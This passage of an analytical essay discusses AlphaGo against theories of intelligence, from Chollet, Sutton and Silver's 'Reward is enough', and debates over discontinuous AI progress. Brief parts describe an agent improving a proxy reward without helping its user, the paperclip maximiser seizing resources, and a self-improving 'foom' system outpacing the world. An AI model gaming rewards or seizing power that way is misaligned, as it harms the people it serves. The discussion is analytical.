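AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, while a professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000. Chollet says a fair comparison has to be made at the same level of skill, and AlphaGo Zero ended far above human level. But even if it needed only a tenth of its games to match a professional, it would still have played about nine times as many as the professional. The professional also learns from teachers and books, which pass on what earlier generations discovered, so counting games understates human experience.

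Taken literally, though, the formula discounts Go for a different reason. It measures programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run. A very short program can play perfect Go by exhaustive minimax search, although in practice it would never finish its first move. AlphaGo Zero already contains the rules, which are most of what that program needs, so *P* is close to 1 and *GD* is close to 0. Go therefore adds almost nothing to the system's score, whether it trains on a hundred games or five million, and almost nothing to the score of a person who has just read the rules.

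Chollet might accept this, since he considers board games poor tests of intelligence. But it means his formula doesn't express the common objection that AlphaGo Zero practised too much, which makes sense only when computing time is limited. He mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions to the definition, and they would be essential for Go.

He claims his definition is a useful target for research, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that benchmarks built on this definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The same paper says the strength of the approach is that a system can't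 easily meet the standard just by accumulating training data.

### How people learn a new game

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) make a related case from cognitive science in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They distinguish recognising patterns, which lets a learner predict what will score well, from building a model of how something works. They think people learn mainly by building models, and that this explains why people can learn so much from so little data.

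A child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game can see what the figure on the screen is trying to get and avoid, and so learns which objects are good and which are dangerous before touching the controls. Lake and colleagues trace this to a basic grasp of physics, including the idea that objects persist and are solid, and of other people's goals, both of which appear in infancy.

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program trained for the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each game, while the professional games tester in the same study practised each game for about two hours.

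A model also helps when the goal changes. Someone who understands Breakout can immediately try to lose as slowly as possible, or to finish with exactly 100 points, because the ball and paddle still work the same way. A program that has learned only which actions lead to a high score has to start learning again. Even MuZero's learned model may leave out information that a new goal requires, because it covers only what the search needs for the original goal.

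Lake and colleagues limit this argument to AI that is meant to resemble human thought, and say it has little relevance to researchers with other aims. It is therefore narrower than a claim that game programs aren't intelligent. They also thought networks might learn the missing structure from related tasks, without anyone building it in.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 support parts of this account. GPT-6 Astra learned new games quickly by modelling their objects and rules, much as Lake and colleagues said people do. But no one had to program a theory of physics or psychology into it for these games. Its ability to build models most likely came from its earlier training, so very inefficient training can produce a system that learns new games with human-like efficiency.

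### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side treats the large amount of computation as a strength. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

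Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) recounts how brute-force search on special hardware beat chess programs built around human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar course twenty years later, when DeepMind's programs became stronger without human games or hand-designed features.

Chollet and Sutton disagree less about these facts than about what to do with them. Chollet accepts that using data to gain skill is a fair strategy for anyone who only wants the skill. Sutton argues that the price of computation keeps falling, so a method that can turn more computation into more skill is more useful than a clever but fixed one.

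The record in games is less uniform than Sutton's essay suggests. Pluribus needed little computing but a great deal of poker knowledge. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, fits Sutton's preference for general methods better, but its success came from a better algorithm, not a bigger budget. As Marcus argued about AlphaZero, people still choose the search and the network design.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that scale has kept winning, but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for that to continue. The answer depends partly on whether a problem can be simulated. Cheaper chips lower the cost of gaining experience in Go but not in medicine, where patients take just as long to recover.

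### The argument that reward is enough

Sutton's essay is about which methods win. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and argue that a learning method of this kind could produce general intelligence. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of his co-authors. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A goal can be expressed as a reward, a single number that an agent receives at each step and tries to make as large as possible in total.
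2. In a rich environment, getting a lot of reward takes many abilities. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves.
3. An agent that maximises its reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities, already working together.
4. An agent can learn to maximise reward by trial and error. A powerful enough learner in an environment as complex as the natural world could therefore become generally intelligent.

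"Reward is enough" (2021) argues that the exact reward matters little. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero. Go researchers had long used separate methods for openings, tactics, the shapes of groups and endgames, and they struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these together from the outcomes of its games, and the same algorithm learned a different set of abilities in chess. Silver and colleagues take this as a small version of what would happen in a richer world, but they concede that Go and chess are far narrower than the environments animals face.

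Steps two and three, the philosophical core of the argument, are hard to deny but close to true by definition, since any agent that succeeds must have the abilities that success requires. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply to the paper, argues that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it without offering specific evidence.

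Step four is the substantive claim, and Silver and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they allow that the necessary algorithms may not exist yet. An agent could satisfy the hypothesis and still be useless, for example if it needed a million lifetimes to learn to cross a road.

KataGo also shows how much Silver and colleagues' argument depends on what counts as a "rich" environment. They expect an agent to acquire the abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment. KataGo seldom needed to judge a ring correctly during self-play, so it never learned to. Diplomacy raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a program playing against copies of itself doesn't need to be able to cooperate with people. An advocate can reply that the environment should have included people, but then the program would have to practice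 with them at human speed.

### Is one number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute the first step of Silver and colleagues' argument. They agree that a Go program may have one clear objective, but argue that most agents outside games have several conflicting ones. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can be a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that there are some reasonable compromises that no weighted sum can select.

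In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot can choose among three plans, each with a score for speed and another for safety.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Equal weights | Smaller of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the reckless plan scores 10*w* and the very cautious plan scores 10(1 − *w*). For any *w*, at least one of these scores is 5 or more. The balanced plan always scores 4, so no choice of weights selects it, although many people would prefer it.

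Silver and colleagues could answer the mathematical objection by using the last column, the smaller of the two scores, as the reward. It is also a single number, and a robot that received it at the end of each trip would choose the balanced plan. The objection therefore rules out weighted sums but not every single-number reward. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences can't be expressed as one number, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties.

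Their point about changing goals is stronger in practice. An agent that receives only a combined total can't determine how much came from speed and how much from safety, so it has little basis for adjusting if its owner's priorities change. An agent that tracks the two separately can learn about both and adjust almost immediately. Lake and colleagues found the same flexibility in people.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain, which matter on different timescales. They acknowledge that evolution produced these animals by optimising for reproductive success alone. The example therefore partly supports Silver and colleagues, since a single objective led to creatures with many. Vamplew and colleagues reply that designers would do better to specify several objectives directly than to wait for an agent to develop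 them.

Their last objection concerns safety. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Less extreme agents may also behave in ways that are fine in a game but harmful elsewhere. Bluffing is a good strategy in poker, but Vamplew and colleagues would not want software that trades a household's solar power to submit bluff bids to the electricity market.

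### The trained system or the training method

Much of the dispute comes from applying the word "intelligence" to different things. In Chollet's scheme, AlphaZero's training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the finished Go network is only a "skill program" that the algorithm produced before it stopped. The network's high win rate is therefore little evidence of the algorithm's intelligence unless we know what the process needed to achieve it. Silver and colleagues define intelligence by what an agent achieves, so AlphaZero's play counts directly as evidence of intelligence. They also have in mind an agent that learns throughout its life, which would never have a finished product separate from the learning process.

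*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a way to keep both ideas by treating learning efficiency as a flow and the useful structure a system has built up as a stock. A trained program that no longer learns has zero current efficiency but keeps its stock, just as a retired surgeon still knows anatomy. In these terms, AlphaZero's network has a large stock that is useful for only one game.

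Language models can count as both skill programs and intelligent systems under Chollet's distinction. GPT-6 Astra is a skill program because its fixed weights are the product of training. But it also counts as an intelligent system, because it acquires a skill when it works out an unfamiliar game and writes a plan for it. Its score is therefore much stronger evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than a win at Go is.

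Chollet's supporters can fairly claim that his approach exposed a real weakness, because in March 2026 models that were good at many other tasks scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Sutton's supporters can claim that general methods and more computation removed most of that weakness within six months. In 2019 Chollet had left open whether deep learning could generalise more strongly, and asked for a demonstration that controlled for prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 controls for experience within each game by counting actions. It controls much less well for what a model learned beforehand, and Chollet's rules for comparing people with machines require both to have similar prior knowledge. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it learns new games quickly, but weaker evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person overall.

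The distinction may become even less clear if the learning method is itself learned. A blog post, onepercentrule's *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, reports an interview in which Silver confirmed that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm. According to the post, the new algorithm did better than those designed by people. If so, computation can improve the part of the system that Chollet considers intelligent.

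### Where rewards would come from

The other real disagreement is whether the world outside games supplies rewards a program can learn from. A Go program gets an exact result after every game. Vamplew and colleagues point out that calling a squirrel's reward "survival" doesn't explain how to build the signal, and that rewards often lead to unintended behaviour even in simple systems.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit language models trained on human data with "a sweeping level of generality", but expect the next generation of agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They propose using measurements that the world already provides as rewards. An agent helping someone get fit could learn from that person's heart rate and sleep, and one teaching a language could learn from exam results. The user's feedback would help decide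 which measurements matter. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, writes that Silver and Sutton's essay is an excerpt from a forthcoming book and builds on AlphaProof.

AlphaProof and the reasoning models that learned from checkable answers are the best recent evidence for this programme, because they show that trial and error can produce impressive abilities beyond games. But checking a proof in Lean or an answer against a key gives nearly the same kind of exact result as a finished game of Go. Heart rate is a much poorer guide to health, since it responds to coffee and stress as well as to exercise, and an agent might improve the number without helping the person. Current models also first gained their breadth from human text. Reinforcement learning then improved models that could already do many things, so their success doesn't show that reward is enough by itself.

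Hassabis, who ran DeepMind throughout this work, takes a position between the two sides. In 2026 he described AlphaGo's search and planning as one of three ingredients he thinks will be critical for artificial general intelligence. The others are models of the physical world, which he expects Gemini to provide, and the use of specialised tools such as AlphaFold. But AlphaGo does not pass his test of true invention, which is to create a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

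Inventing a playable game is no longer difficult, and a language model wrote 26 for the GAMESMITH experiments. Researchers could partly measure a new game's depth by having a program like AlphaZero learn it, then checking whether the program kept improving for a long time and whether both sides had a fair chance. But no program can yet check whether a game is elegant or worth studying. People would have to play it, probably for years, and decide whether they wanted to continue.

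## The dispute over what AlphaGo implied about the pace of AI

Many people remember AlphaGo as arriving about ten years early, and some took it as a sign that AI in general could leap ahead suddenly. That inference holds only if AlphaGo was well above the trend in Go and progress in Go is evidence about AI systems with much broader abilities.

### What people expected before 2016

The ten-year figure comes largely from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and told Wired in 2014 that a program might need another decade to beat the best players. Others expected it sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) recalls asking the poker researcher Michael Bowling about a year earlier. Bowling predicted it would take at most five years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman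 Go in four years, which was one year off.

These are a few individual opinions, and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey. Yamashita's successful forecast is also less impressive because progress slowed after 2011, and he would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015.

### Was AlphaGo above the trend?

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year, though unevenly. In the 1990s, for example, they gained four stones in one year and none in another three years.

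Before AlphaGo, programs were already beating top professionals when given a handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Zen beat the 9 dan professional Takemiya Masaki with four extra stones in March 2012, though it is unclear how seriously professionals took such exhibition games. CWI's *Densei matches* lists a four-stone win for Crazy Stone over the 9 dan Yoda Norimoto in March 2014.

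computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts such results on one scale. It equates a 9 dan professional with a 9 dan amateur, and counts a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½. A program that beats a 9 dan with four stones therefore plays at roughly 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan, and needs another 3.5 stones to win without a handicap.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap in March 2016. Three months later, the Go program Zen still needed a two-stone handicap to beat a 6 dan professional, according to computer-go.info, which puts Zen at about 6.5 dan. The table compares AlphaGo with three possible trends.

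| Starting point | Assumed pace | Expected win over a 9 dan | AlphaGo was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen, March 2012 (5.5 dan) | One stone a year | September 2015 | Half a year late |
| Crazy Stone, March 2014 (5.5 dan) | One stone a year | September 2017 | A year and a half early |
| Zen, June 2016 (6.5 dan) | Zen's own pace since 2012 | Early 2027 | About eleven years early |

These figures are rough, because a win shows only that a program was probably at least that strong, and one stone more or less moves the last date by four years. But they explain how informed people could disagree. AlphaGo arrived roughly on time by the long-run trend, but it was a big jump over how other programs were performing.

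AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, measures such jumps by how many years they would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. The investigation's 21 case studies include chess but not Go. *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable was a four-year jump in 2008. By AI Impacts' standard, AlphaGo's win over Lee was a moderate discontinuity only on the last row of the table.

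How fast progress appears also depends on the period measured. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took at least thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. They crossed the professional part of that range in about two years.

### Counting hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's strength had to be adjusted for the resources DeepMind put into it. In DeepMind's tests, adding hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. With only one GPU, it would have been barely stronger than the earlier programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version used 280 GPUs, reportedly far more hardware than any earlier Go program.

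Going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so AlphaGo gained at least 100 points per doubling. Grace had found gains of about the same size for older Go programs, and the gains shrank as the programs got stronger. AlphaGo therefore used extra hardware about as well as its predecessors did, but it had much more of it.

DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most earlier programs had come from individuals, pairs or university groups. It had a large collection of human games too, though nobody could yet judge how important they were. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't clear whether it was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for these factors.

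The adjustment is reasonable, but it can explain away too much of the jump. Hardware helps only a program that can use it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until Monte Carlo tree search let them use the extra power. And a year and a half after the Lee match, AlphaGo Zero was much stronger on a twelfth as many chips. Attributing the jump to a company's decision to spend more is also little comfort to someone worried about sudden progress, because a company could do the same in another field.

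### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world put together, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this could happen. Hanson expected progress to come from many companies, each building up knowledge and specialised components that others could buy.

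AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that the need for accumulated knowledge would slow AI down, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI to come from an ecology of suppliers, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero with a fairly simple design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and no program had needed to improve its own design for this to happen.

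Yudkowsky argued that if progress has to be slow and tied to one domain even for a fully general system, it should not look as fast as AlphaGo's before anyone has found what makes humans general. He did not claim that AlphaGo was a general AI. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

How quickly AlphaGo Zero learned depends partly on whether one counts days or games. It needed only three days because a computer can play millions of games in that time, not because it needed little practice. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that the real world may contain many facts that are hard to learn however fast a program thinks. He considered this dangerous to rely on, but Go does differ from fields such as medicine in this way, and AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about how large the difference is.

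Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve, compared with the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, rather than at one task. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and thought one more tool was little evidence about whether a few of them would ever be enough for such a broad range of tasks. In his experience, software that does something broad is a complicated combination of simple tools, and most of the work of building it is managing that complexity.

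This is a good answer to the claim that AlphaGo Zero shows a foom is likely, but a weaker reason to ignore the result altogether. Earlier Go programs were themselves complicated combinations of parts, and DeepMind replaced most of those parts with one network and a search. That is some evidence that a simple method can replace a complicated one, at least where it can practise without limit.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that would shift Hanson's view: examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that the best evidence would be the complexity that strong, broad systems turn out to have.

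AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for Go are nearly all one needs for a large class of intellectual work. A method that masters Go might then need only small additions to do that work. AI Impacts found this argument weak without a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple. It had also heard the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with the same system, but had not investigated it, and asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into building such a system.

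### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reason for expecting gradual progress. He argues that when many people are working on something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version before anyone builds a very good one, and that jumps are more likely where few people have tried. In an exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with this view, and Christiano rejected that with growing frustration.

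*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the best argument on Yudkowsky's side. Nearly everything in AlphaGo already existed, including the types of network and the chips, but these "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A series of small technical steps can therefore produce a large jump in what a program can do.

The history of computer Go supports Christiano here. The field was small and had little money in it until DeepMind and Facebook arrived, so his view allows a jump. But this kind of explanation is easy to supply afterwards. Yudkowsky pressed him on this with EfficientZero, then a new descendant of MuZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. He asked whether it would count against Christiano's view if EfficientZero really needed three, five or ten times less practice than the previous best program, or whether Christiano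 would excuse the result because few people had been working on that measure.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore differ on what counts as a jump. Yudkowsky accepts a sharp break in a measured ability, even if every ingredient is old, while Christiano requires the break to be in something people were already trying hard to improve, and preferably something economically important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree on one forecast, the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8%, and Yudkowsky said 16% or more. Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. That shift is modest, but the result is better evidence than anything either man said about AlphaGo, because they made these forecasts in advance.

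### Winning with as little practice as a person

A 2016 survey led by Grace asked machine-learning researchers when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. This condition removes the advantage AlphaGo had from practising on many more games. The survey estimated that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life. The median forecast was 17.6 years, or about 2034.

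No published program appears to have done this. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used nearly a hundred times as many games, and even AlphaGo's first network, which played only at amateur level, learned from about three times as many. Few researchers have had a reason to try, since practice games are easy to generate, so the lack of a success is weaker evidence that it can't be done than it would be if companies were pursuing the goal.

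The question counts games of Go but not other experience, so a language model that had read every Go book and then played 50,000 games might qualify. Its success would show that knowledge from elsewhere can replace practice, which is different from learning Go efficiently from nothing.

### What happened next

Broad ability came instead from language models trained on human text, and developers added game-style reinforcement learning only later. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn Go without human knowledge, but nobody has matched the breadth of language models without using such knowledge.

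Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could achieve a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a standard type of network and a lot of computing power to beat many specialised programs. This is the evidence Hanson had asked for, and it counts against his view, because the strongest broad systems do not have the intricate, hand-assembled structure he expected. He had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too long.

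Hanson was closer to right about the importance of accumulated knowledge. In language models, the complexity is in the training text, which took millions of people to write. He was also right to doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind. DeepMind's lead was short even in Go, where Facebook's ELF OpenGo was superhuman by 2018. When GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, other companies matched it within weeks.

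The record is mixed for Christiano. Each generation of language models had a weaker but useful predecessor, and spending grew, much as he expected. Scores on individual tests changed far less smoothly. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold in roughly two months on the same harness. He could answer that the test was only six months old. Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of excuse, but it may be true.

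None of this tests the central claim of the 2008 debate, that a system which improves its own design could gain a growing lead over the rest of the world. AlphaGo's training changed only the weights of its networks. People designed each new version, chose what to simplify and decided when to stop.
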